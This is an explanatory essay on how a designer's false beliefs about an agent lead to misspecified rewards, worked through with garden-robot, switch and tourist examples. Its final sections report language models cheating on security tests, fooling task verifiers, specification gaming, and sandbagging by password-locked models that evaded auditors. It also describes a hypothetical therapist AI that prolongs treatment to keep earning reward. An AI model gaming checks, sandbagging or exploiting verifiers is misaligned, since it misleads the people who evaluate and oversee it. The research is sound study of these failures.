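# Reward specifications written under false beliefs about what the agent can do

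## How a designer gets from a wish to a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total numerical score. A designer, who may be one person or a team, writes the reward function, the rule that assigns scores to what happens. When the highest-scoring behaviour is not what the designer wanted, researchers call the problem reward misspecification.

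Bad reward functions are usually explained by the difficulty of putting human wishes into numbers. A designer may also write one when she knows what she wants, because she is wrong about what the program can do, what its actions bring about or where it will act. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argued in *Goal Alignment* that research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people really want, had largely overlooked such false beliefs, even though everything a person tells a system reflects what she believes about it.

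### The garden robot

Suppose a robot carries tools from a house to a garden shed. The robot is the *agent*, and everything around it (lawn, path, shed, flowerbed) is the *environment*. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, which here is mostly the robot's position. The agent picks an *action*, such as one step north, and the environment changes to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

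After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, writes the reward function as R(x, u), where x is the state and u is the action. The goal is a high total reward over the long run, so a good policy may accept a low reward now for higher ones later. Some agents use a model of the environment to predict the results of an action before taking it, while others work by trial and error without a model.

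The designer wants the tools in the shed quickly, so she writes a reward of −1 for every step until the robot arrives. The garden path takes twelve steps and scores −12, while a slower trip of twenty steps scores −20. A straight line would take only seven steps, but it runs through a flowerbed with a raised stone border. She is fond of the flowers, but she leaves them out of the reward because she believes the robot cannot climb the border.

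The robot can, in fact, drive through the flower bed. The straight route scores −7, so a competent learning algorithm finds it, and the robot drives over the flowers on every trip. A penalty of more than five points for entering the bed would have made the path the better route. The designer could do the arithmetic and knew she wanted the flowers protected, but she saw no reason to add a penalty because she thought the robot couldn't enter the bed.

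The function she wrote is the *proxy reward*. The *intended reward* is the one that would express what she wants in every situation, if such a function exists. Both are part of the *specification*, which is everything that defines success for the agent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes the environment and the training algorithm in the specification, along with the reward, and describes misspecification as a gap between what the designer intended and what she implemented. That gap can have quite different causes.

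### What goes into the choice of a reward

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a designer who starts with behaviour she wants to see, then looks for a reward function that she believes will produce it when maximised. To judge a candidate, she has to imagine how an agent would behave when maximising it. The result depends on what she wants and on her beliefs about which actions the agent has, what those actions do, where it will act, and how well it plans. Those four beliefs make up the designer's model, but the real agent's behaviour will depend on the true model.

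The garden designer imagines the robot stopping at the border, so every route she can picture already avoids the flowers and a penalty for trampling them seems unnecessary. Asking her for a full list of states to seek and avoid would not have helped. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that such a list can be far longer than a compact reward function, and that people may leave out states they think are impossible, such as a household robot jumping onto a table. A designer may therefore omit an outcome because she does not mind it or because she thinks it cannot happen, and the reward function looks the same in both cases.

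The choice of reward also depends, less obviously, on how well the robot can plan. Suppose the garden robot can look only three steps ahead. From the house, every sequence of three steps scores −3, so the robot has no reason to prefer one direction to another. A designer who knew this would add guidance, perhaps a small bonus for progress along the path.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this kind of adjustment in simulation. A simulated bird hunts for worms in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, and the designer's goal is the number of worms eaten. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions it needs eight to foresee a meal. Some birds received the designer's goal as their reward. Others received a mixture of that goal and a bonus for actions they had not tried lately, which the experimenters tuned separately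 for each planning depth. With no look-ahead, both groups moved at random. With eight steps or more, the designer's goal alone produced the best behaviour, so the bonus could add nothing. At depths between these, the mixture helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead.

A reward that differs from the designer's own goal may be the better one for a short-sighted agent, and how it should differ depends on how short-sighted the agent is. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this advantage disappears for an agent without limits. A designer who misjudges an agent's limits may add guidance that a strong planner does not need, or leave out guidance that a weak one needs.

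### A test for telling the errors apart

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the designer would write a different reward if she had correct beliefs about the agent and its surroundings but the same values. If she would, the reward rests on a *belief error*. If she would write the same reward and it still misstates what she wants, it contains a *value error*.

The flowerbed is an easy case because a designer who saw a film of the robot climbing the border would add the penalty without caring any more about flowers than before. The traffic example in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) can illustrate a value error. Its true objective combines commute time with acceleration, which matters because of carbon emissions. The paper uses "misweighting" for a proxy reward that contains the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. A designer who set the weight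 on acceleration too low because she never thought hard about the trade-off would set it too low again even after a complete briefing on the cars.

However, the formula alone is not enough to tell which error she made, because that depends on why she chose the weight. If she had set it low because she believed the cars could hardly accelerate anyway, the same number would be a belief error.

A coding mistake changes neither what the designer wants nor what she believes about the agent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward while a text generator was being trained. Ordinarily that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the output close to natural language, and the result was fluent text that was as bad as the reward could make it. The error was in the code,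 and no fact about the model would have changed the reward the researchers meant to write. Coding mistakes still happen at leading companies. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the written reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. The test therefore has to concern the reward the designer meant to write, with a separate check that the machine is running that reward.

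It also needs a limit on which beliefs to correct. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises the case of a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it barely affects health. If that belief were corrected, the person would no longer value smoking. Likewise, the garden designer might want speed only because she wrongly thinks tools rust within minutes of leaving the house. Her reward would then express a wish she really has, and her mistake would be about rust rather than the robot. Whether a system should serve the wish a person has or the one she would have with better information is a separate question from whether she understood the agent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats the first question as part of deciding what to align a system with.

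The test is harder to apply when the designer is unsure what the agent can do. Suppose she thought there was a one in five chance that the robot could climb the border, and still left the flowers out of the reward. She would have added the penalty if she had known the robot could climb, so the test points to a belief error. But she should have added it even at those odds, because it takes one line of code and has no effect if the robot can't climb. Some of the fault therefore lies in how she turned her wishes into a reward, even though better information would have prevented the mistake. There may be no clean way to classify such cases, but it seems fairest to call a reward a pure belief error only if it was a sensible choice given what the designer believed at the time.

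Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer terms that fit such cases better than "true" and "false". They describe the designer's uncertainty as a probability distribution over how the environment works, what state it starts in and what the true reward is, and they trace it to two sources. *Empirical uncertainty* is ignorance of the facts. *Specification uncertainty* arises when she could in principle write a correct specification but has not yet put in the time and effort. Doubt about how the environment works can come from either source. They assume that doubt about the reward comes only from specification uncertainty, since a person with enough time could state her own preferences. The half-suspecting designer has both kinds of uncertainty, because she does not know whether the wheels will grip and has not taken the time to write down what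 the flowers are worth to her.

At the other extreme, the designer has no opinion because the question never came up. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) think false assumptions are more likely to get into a specification this way. They imagine a traffic-optimisation task whose designer assumes that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes that a clever agent could find. She may never have put that assumption into words, but it still counts as a belief error by the test, because telling her about the flaws would change what she writes.

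### Four kinds of belief error, in two directions

A belief error can concern the agent's actions, their effects, its surroundings or its skill at planning. It can also run in two directions. A designer whose estimate is too low credits the agent with less than it can do, and tends to leave out a prohibition. One whose estimate is too high credits it with more, and tends to leave out help, or to ask for something the agent cannot deliver. In the garden the combinations look like this:

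| What she is wrong about | Too low: the robot can do more than she thinks | Too high: the robot can do less than she thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | She thinks it cannot climb the border, and it can | She thinks it can open the shed door, and it has no arm |
| Effects | She thinks a bump only nudges a flowerpot, and it knocks the pot over | She thinks the brakes stop it at once, and it skids on wet stone |
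| Surroundings | She thinks the gate is always shut, and an open gate gives it a short cut along the road | She thinks the path is clear, and a hose lies across it |
| Planning skill | She pays it well for each path marker it passes, and it works out that circling one marker pays best | She expects it to work out the whole route, and it looks three steps ahead and wanders |

The literature has examples of most of these. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's earlier paper, a user overestimates what a household robot can do. The user asks for tea, hoping for the good leaves, and supplies a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch them, but the robot cannot climb ladders. If it followed its own easiest plan, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, which satisfies the request as stated. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which presents a method for inferring the intended reward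 from the proxy, starts with a designer who is wrong about the agent's surroundings. The designer has lava-free terrain in mind and writes a reward that ignores lava. Kenton and colleagues describe the same oversight more generally, as a failure to consider which unfamiliar situations the agent will meet after training.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Climbing the border could count as an action the designer did not know about, or as an unexpected effect of driving forward, which she did know about. The classification depends on how finely one describes the actions, and it hardly matters for the designer's purposes.

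A designer can also be wrong about an agent without overrating or underrating it. In an example from *Expectation Alignment*, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. She rewards the agent for pressing the switch she thinks is safe, and it ends up in the unsafe state.

False beliefs can also distort the reward when people rate an agent's behaviour instead of writing a formula. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) deals with raters who misjudge what they have watched, for instance by believing that a robot has grasped a ball when it has not. These raters are wrong about what the agent did rather than what it could do, but the resulting reward can be flawed in much the same way.

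### Why the difference matters for remedies

A method for clarifying a designer's values may not correct her false beliefs. If asked whether speed is all she wants from the robot, the garden designer will sincerely say yes, because nothing else she cares about would be affected in the garden she imagines. Mechergui and Sreedharan expect such direct questions to fail for that reason. Similarly, a customer ordering tea doesn't specify that it must contain water, because she doesn't imagine it made any other way. Asking whether she would mind tea without water does work, but the questioner must first think of that possibility, and the person who knows what she wants is the least likely to think of it.

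Reflecting longer on flowers and speed has the same weakness, as does tuning the weights more finely. Watching the film of the robot climbing the border settles the flowerbed question in a minute, but no film of the cars can show the traffic designer how much she ought to care about emissions. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly list capturing a task in a reward function and avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain as separate challenges.

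## How a false belief makes a reward function wrong

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan precisely define the kind of mistake the garden designer made. They describe a task as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. It consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting state. The transition function gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, so later rewards count for less.

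They then set the reward aside and compare two versions of everything else, the designer's model and the true model. Both have the same states and starting point. In the garden example, the states include the squares of the flowerbed, and the models differ only in what happens when the robot drives at the border.

### Wishes as visits to states

The designer's wishes need a form that makes sense in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan use *occupancy frequency*, which measures how much of its time an agent following a policy spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. If γ is 0.9, a visit after t steps counts for 0.9ᵗ, and multiplying each state's total by 0.1 makes all the occupancies add up to 1. If the straight route puts the robot in the flowerbed after three steps and again after four, the bed's occupancy is 0.1 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴), or about 0.14. On the path it is zero. If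 the robot stays in the shed once it arrives, the shed's occupancy is 0.9⁷ (about 0.48) by the straight route and 0.9¹² (about 0.28) by the path.

A policy's score is the reward times the occupancy, summed over every state and action. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is the policy's total discounted reward.

An expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number between 0 and 1, and it limits the combined occupancy of those states. The garden designer's *expectation set* contains two expectations: the shed's occupancy must be greater than 0, and the flowerbed's must equal 0. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim only that this form can express most wishes about where an agent should and should not go. They do not assume that people think in such numbers.

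### Good enough for the designer, wrong for the robot

Mechergui and Sreedharan represent the designer's predictions about the robot as a *planning function*, which takes a model and a reward and returns the set of policies she thinks the robot might choose. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy in that set meets all her expectations according to her own model.

A reward is human-sufficient only if every policy the designer believes is optimal is acceptable to her. If the garden reward were zero everywhere, all policies would tie, including those that leave the robot in the house, so she would reject it. With −1 per step, she expects only the twelve-step path to be optimal. That path reaches the shed and avoids the flowers, so the reward is human-sufficient.

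A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the true model breaks at least one expectation. The straight route is optimal in the true model, and it gives the flowerbed an occupancy of 0.14 when the designer expects 0, so her human-sufficient reward is misspecified. With a six-point penalty for entering the bed, the reward would still be human-sufficient but no longer misspecified.

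She had no reason to include the penalty. In her model no policy ever enters the bed, so any reward she assigns to it is multiplied by an occupancy of zero. She would predict the same behaviour whether she wrote −6, 0 or +100 there, even though this number matters most in the real garden.

### When no reward will do

The reward in the flowerbed example can be repaired so that it works in both models, but Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that some tasks have no such repair. Their Theorem 1 states that for some pairs of models and expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

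The proof uses the two switches that the supervisor has mixed up. Suppose she believes the left one leads to the safe end state, when in fact the right one does. She expects the agent to visit the safe state and never the unsafe one. Once the agent reaches either end state, it can no longer act.

In this framework, each reward is assigned to a state-action pair. Since the agent acts only at the start, a reward function consists of two numbers, one for each switch. The first three rows of this table cover all the possibilities, and the last row shows a reward that the framework does not allow.

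| What earns the reward | Where she expects the agent to end up | Where it really ends up |
|---|---|---|
| The left switch pays more | Safe | Unsafe |
| The right switch pays more | Unsafe | Safe |
| Both switches pay the same | Either | Either |
| Arriving in the safe state pays | Safe | Safe |

She will accept a reward function only if it gives more reward for pressing the left switch, but in the true model a reward function is correct only if it gives more for pressing the right switch. Even if she accepted equal rewards because she expected the agent to break ties in favour of the left switch, the reward function would still be wrong, because pressing left would be an optimal policy in the true model and leads to the unsafe state.

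The agent can reach safety, and a reward exists that would lead it there, but the supervisor would refuse to write that reward because in her model it leads to disaster. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single true reward in such a case. They take this to rule out inverse reward design, which looks for one reward that fits both settings. They would have the agent aim to meet the supervisor's expectations instead, since "reach the safe state" means the same thing in both models. A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets those expectations in the true model.

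*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains an earlier, similar result. In that paper, a task can be a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures the task if all those policies are optimal and every other policy scores less. The paper proves that even when a task can be captured in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that captures it in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know exactly which environment the agent will face. The tasks in this proof concern what the agent does, while the expectations in Mechergui and Sreedharan's work concern where it goes.

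The paper also describes an efficient algorithm for a designer who knows that she is unsure about the environment. Given a finite list of possible environments, it finds a reward that works in all of them if one exists. The algorithm would not help the switch supervisor, because she is certain about her switches and would list only the environment she wrongly believes in.

### What the theorem depends on

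The switch example relies on an odd restriction, since the supervisor cares which state the agent reaches but can reward only switch presses. If she could instead give a reward of 1 for reaching the safe state and 0 for reaching the unsafe one, she would expect the agent to press left, but the real agent would press right and reach the safe state. The same reward would work under both her model and the correct one, even though she was completely wrong about the switches.

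The restriction exists because the agent cannot act in an end state, so there is no action there to reward. This rule also causes a problem for the definitions. The occupancy of a state is a sum over the actions the agent takes in it, so an end state has zero occupancy even when the agent reaches it. Adding a "wait" action to the end states would fix the occupancy measure, but the supervisor could then reward waiting in the safe state, and the counterexample would no longer work. In their own experiments, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states alone.

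Research on learning rewards from demonstrations also favours rewards that depend on states. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines a *disentangled* reward as one that produces the same optimal policy as the real reward under a range of dynamics, meaning ways actions might change the state. To get one, its method makes the learned function depend only on the current state. *f-IRL* (2020) gives a matching theorem that a reward disentangled with respect to all possible dynamics must depend on the state alone. A reward for pressing the left switch fails this condition, because pressing it has a different effect once someone rewires the switches.

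State rewards fix the problem in the switch example, but the theorem still holds. Suppose the designer wants the robot to visit both a greenhouse and a shed on a slippery slope. The robot can drive from the house to either building. If it goes to the upper one, it stays there for one step, then slides down to the lower one and can never climb back. The designer wants the robot to go to the greenhouse first because she believes it is the upper building, but the upper building is actually the shed.

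In her model, a robot that heads for the greenhouse spends one step there and the rest of its time in the shed, while a robot that heads for the shed spends all its time there. The two trips differ only in the first step after leaving the house, when one robot is in the greenhouse and the other is in the shed. In the true model, a robot that heads for the greenhouse stays there for good, while a robot that heads for the shed spends one step there and the rest of its time in the greenhouse. These trips also differ only in that first step, and in the same way.

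The difference in score between the two trips is therefore the same in both models, whatever reward she assigns to time in each building or to setting off towards one of them. Any reward that makes the robot go to the greenhouse first in her model also makes it go there first in reality, and then it never reaches the shed. Rewarding states fails here because no single state represents having visited both buildings.

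Mechergui and Sreedharan mention that it would help to enlarge the state so that it records where the robot has been. A reward for having visited both buildings would then work in both models. The theorem thus seems to matter when the reward can't express the wanted outcome directly and the designer has to reward intermediate steps whose effects she has misjudged.

Every reward also counts as misspecified when the robot cannot do what the designer expects, however she writes the reward. If she expects a robot without an arm to open the shed door, for example, all its policies break her expectation. The most the robot can do is recognise that it cannot meet the expectation.

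### Rewarding ends and rewarding means

A designer who distrusts her own beliefs might reward only the outcome she wants and leave the method to the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, quote this advice from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote that the reward signal is the wrong place for knowledge about how to do the task. The paper distinguishes *terminal* goals, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals, which they want as steps towards something else. It then shows how badly even a small reward for an instrumental goal can turn out.

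The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has only a small chance of reaching a middle state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a hundred. An agent that always tries to move needs about 102 steps for each round trip and gains 99 points, an average of 0.97 per step. The designer correctly believes that the middle state lies on the way to the goal, so she replaces its one-point penalty with a reward of 5. Under her reward function, an agent that keeps moving averages 1.03 per step and one that stays in the middle state averages 5, so the agent stays there. Under the true reward, it loses a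 point at every step, which is the worst average possible in this environment.

The designer knew the route but misjudged how an agent would respond to the reward. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's terms, the fault lies in her planning function, because her model of the environment is accurate. Marklund and colleagues attribute the problem to two features of the environment: the agent cannot visit the valuable state often, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful only as a step. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. Such resistance is a step towards recovery, but a cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward, so the therapist could score best by prompting short abstentions forever.

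Rewarding only ends has drawbacks too. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task has little to learn from along the way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that rewards for progress can speed up learning. Rewarding only ends can also permit harmful means. The garden designer rewarded the quick arrival of the tools, which left the robot free to choose its route. Her reward could therefore still work if she was wrong about the means in many ways. If a fallen branch had blocked the path, for example, the robot would have found another way without any change to the reward. But the freedom to choose its route also let the robot drive through the flowerbed.

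A designer who rewards an outcome rewards every method of reaching it, including methods she does not know exist. If she rewards specific steps instead, she relies on her beliefs about which steps work and how the agent will respond to those rewards. She can avoid both problems by including everything she cares about in the outcome, so that the agent succeeds only if the tools are in the shed and the flowers are intact. But she has to think of including the flowers, and her model of what the agent can do gives her no reason to.

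### Why people leave out the inevitable and the impossible

In their earlier paper, *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan use no reward function. A state is a list of facts that are true, the result of each action is certain, and the user names the facts she wants to be true at the end. Her stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves everything in it without achieving everything she really wants. In the tea example, the stated goal contains "there is tea" and the real one also contains "the leaves are good".

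In this setting, the user has no weights to balance or trade-offs to quantify, and psychologists have evidence that people plan in terms of goals anyway. The stated goal still differs from the real one, so the difficulty of writing reward functions is unlikely to explain the whole problem. The user may have forgotten some of the missing facts, but she left out others, like the water in the tea, because she took them for granted.

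Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study what people leave out of a request because they think it will happen anyway. A *bottleneck state* lies on every possible route from the start to the goal. In their example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to a famous art museum. Unaware that the city has a metro, the tourist pictures a trip above ground, which has to cross the river and pass through the city centre. Those places are bottlenecks in the tourist's model. The guide, an AI agent that knows the transport network, plans a trip by metro, where the bottlenecks are the station entrance, the transfers and the exit.

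The tourist may have been looking forward to the city centre and may not care about the river. Tulli and colleagues call the bottlenecks that a person wants to visit *implicit subgoals*. The tourist would make the same request for a route to the museum whether they wanted to see the centre or only expected to pass through it.

Tulli and colleagues use a reward function to test whether a state is a bottleneck. They reward reaching the goal, put a larger penalty on the state, and look for the best policy. If that policy still earns a positive total reward, some route to the goal avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. In the tourist's model, no trip to the museum is worth making if the penalty on the city centre is large enough. In the guide's model, the metro trip is still worth making, provided that metro passengers count as bypassing the centre.

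If every route to the museum passes through the centre, as the tourist believes, then every route would earn a bonus for doing so, and, discounting aside, the bonus could not make one route better than another. A flowerbed penalty also seems to have no effect, because no route the garden designer can imagine would incur it. Careful checking may not reveal these mistakes. A designer who tests each line of her reward by imagining the behaviour with and without it will find that these lines change nothing, and she may delete them as unnecessary.

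Whether a state is a bottleneck depends on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. Tulli and colleagues show that the bottlenecks stay the same if each action with several possible results is replaced by separate actions with one certain result each. The tourist could therefore be quite wrong about how often the buses run and still be right about which states are inevitable. But a single metro line that the tourist doesn't know about can make it possible to avoid a state they thought was inevitable.

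In the 2026 published version of the paper, Tulli and colleagues add that roadworks have closed some of the streets, which is why the guide prefers the metro. The tourist then doesn't know that the metro is an option and also counts on streets that may be closed. When the guide cannot pass through all the places the tourist assumes it will, it asks the tourist which of them matter.

### What the definitions leave out

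Mechergui and Sreedharan recognise that people often underestimate a robot's reasoning ability, but they set this aside in *Expectation Alignment*. Their planning function can represent this mistake, since it can return whatever policies the designer expects from a poor planner. However, their definition of misspecification doesn't cover a robot that actually plans poorly, because it considers only policies that are optimal in the true model.

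This definition of misspecification can be too lenient. The repaired garden reward, which penalizes entering the flower bed, is not misspecified, because its optimal policy follows the path and meets both expectations. But a robot that looks only three steps ahead still wanders about near the house when given this reward. The definition can also be too strict. If one optimal policy tramples the flowers, the reward is misspecified even when the robot's learning algorithm would never find that policy.

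An appendix relaxes the assumption on the human side, allowing for a person who reasons imperfectly about the robot. The probability that the person picks a policy is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the policy's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random. The misspecified reward is still defined using a robot that optimises perfectly.

Mechergui and Sreedharan say the assumption that both models share the same states can be relaxed if each state in the robot's model corresponds to one in the designer's, as it would if hers were a simplified version of the true model. But a simplified model can leave out things she cares about. If hers records only the robot's position, then "robot in the shed, flowers intact" and "robot in the shed, flowers crushed" are the same state in it, so both meet or both violate any expectation she has about the end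 of the trip. The garden example avoids this problem because the robot has to be in a particular place to crush the flowers.

The simple expectations used here are also all-or-nothing. If the robot has a one in a million chance of skidding off the path into the bed, the bed's occupancy is above zero and the policy fails, just as it would if the robot drove over the flowers every day. The designer could allow a small occupancy, but she would then have to choose the number, and Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people handle probabilities badly. She may also misjudge whether a policy meets her expectations in her own model.

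They also leave out bugs and other mistakes in writing the reward, and they assume that both models and the planning function are known from the start. A real designer has only her own model, and she can't compare it with the true one until she has evidence of what the agent can do.

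## How designers learn what an agent can do, and how tests mislead them

Designers learn what an agent can do by training it, watching its behavior and revising the reward, or by testing it and reading the scores. Either method can leave a false belief in place, and an encouraging result can make the designer more confident in that belief.

### Writing rewards by trial and error

Most rewards come from trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. For eight of the papers it examined, the researchers described how they arrived at their reward, and all eight teams had adjusted it by hand until the car's behaviour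 satisfied them.

A satisfactory trial shows that one reward worked with one learning algorithm, at one setting, in the places where the agent trained. Booth and colleagues used a simulated grid, with food in one corner and water in another, to test how far such a result generalizes. In each episode, or complete attempt at the task, the agent takes 200 steps and scores a point for each step on which it is not hungry. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step, it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The designer writes the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

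The first experiments involved no human designers. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, changed one setting of the learning algorithm, trained new agents and compared the two rankings of the rewards. If a good reward were good for any learner, the rankings would agree. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave an agreement of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards. One reward produced an average total of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. The difference was smaller in thirty further runs of that pair, but it did not disappear.

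Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is, yet 97% of the participants wrote a more elaborate one. The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, so the other 53% failed to express the task.

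The participants saw few placements of food and water. Each new agent started with a random placement, and a third of the possible ones put food and water in opposite corners, so a single training run had a two in three chance of missing this hard case. Many participants also misjudged how an agent responds to reward. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The middle state in the example from Marklund and colleagues was the same kind of trap. Most participants (83%) chose reward values by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. These are belief errors, because everyone knew the true score but misjudged what an agent would do with a different one.

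Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards to a particular learner, which they call *overfitting*. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least in the easy placements, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose because it ignores which algorithm the participant had chosen, so some of the 15 may have picked the best reward for the agent they were using. The study also covers only one small task with a known true score, which designers outside the laboratory seldom have.

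Overfitting a reward to one learner causes harm when the agent changes. Someone who takes over a reward needs to know which learner it was fitted to, but only one of the ten driving papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. A weak learner can also strengthen a designer's false belief. If the garden robot takes the path in all of its first fifty trials because it hasn't yet discovered the route across the border, the designer will become more confident that the robot cannot climb.

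Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can also write code, now do much of this trial and error. In one run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes, a model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The arm succeeded 89% of the time when trained with the best reward and never when trained with the worst. The model then revised the best one. On benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, rewards produced this way typically outperform those that people write by hand.

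Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. On a benchmark for human-shaped robots, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward for tasks such as walking and crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, a force that video does not show. The raters' judgments of success agreed fairly well with the benchmark on tasks like button-pressing (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on the care tasks (0.36). This is a small check because there were only two raters, both from the research team, though few people would dispute that 3 kilonewtons is too much force. Automation lets designers run more trials, but a trial still corrects only beliefs that bear on something the designer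 measures or can see.

### What a test score depends on

A capability test is a more direct way to find out what an agent can do. Testers give the agent tasks and record the share it completes. *Capability elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Most research on it concerns dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, because companies and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. This research is relevant to reward writing only by inference. Designers need the same kind of information about their agents, but the studies did not measure whether people write better rewards once they have it.

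The wording of the instructions alone can change a score substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 language models 23 computer-security puzzles, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but solved only 26.1% without looking up the answer or reading it from the test's files. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two honestly, so its raw score was five times its honest score.

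The share of puzzles solved honestly was misleading too. It rose to about 34% under a strict prompt that listed forbidden shortcuts and threatened automatic failure. When an agent looks up an answer, a tester can't tell whether it could have worked it out. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 of the 23 puzzles honestly with no instruction, 20 with a mild one and 14 with the strict one. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance accounts for some of the spread, but testers who each tried a different prompt would have formed very different views of the model.

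The agent skill most relevant to a reward writer is often finding *exploits*, ways to score well that the writer did not intend. Researchers call the use of exploits *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when an agent learns it in training. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this skill directly by telling models to get full marks on computer tasks without doing them, by fooling the *verifier*, the program that checks the work. In a first audit of 1,860 tasks, models managed this on 409, or 22%.

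On 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol fooled the verifier in 43.5% of single attempts, but with three attempts it succeeded at least once on 68.6% of the tasks. Three independent attempts would have given 82%, so the successes must have been concentrated on tasks with weaker verifiers. Access to the verifier's code made an even larger difference than the number of attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of attempts when it could not see the code and in 83.3% when it could. A designer who tested that model without the code, then trained it somewhere the code was readable, would have badly underestimated its ability to fool the verifier.

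Further training also changes scores. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model a little more on chosen examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the correct answer to one test question, then gave them the rest of the test. One model that was not underperforming on purpose still gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so its earlier score had understated what it could do after training on one example.

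### Models built to underperform

That study was mainly about *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. Researchers cannot easily study sandbagging in ordinary models because they would not know whether a model was doing it, so they build models that do. A *password-locked* model performs below its ability unless its input contains a set trigger. Its makers know the trigger, so they can measure how far the model's performance falls below its ability.

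Taylor and colleagues ran a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, Oak underperformed only on security puzzles that required tools, and the other three were honest, although two had odd habits such as using many double negatives. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging. After working for 160 hours without training the models, it had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named Cedar as the only one fit to release.

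The investigators' prior expectations caused some of these errors. One honest model was a small public model with inactive layers added to make it look larger. The investigators expected more of a model of its apparent size and took its ordinary failures as signs that it was hiding its ability. They also tried many prompts, hoping that a sandbagging model would improve more than an honest one, but honest models often improved as much or more, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task.

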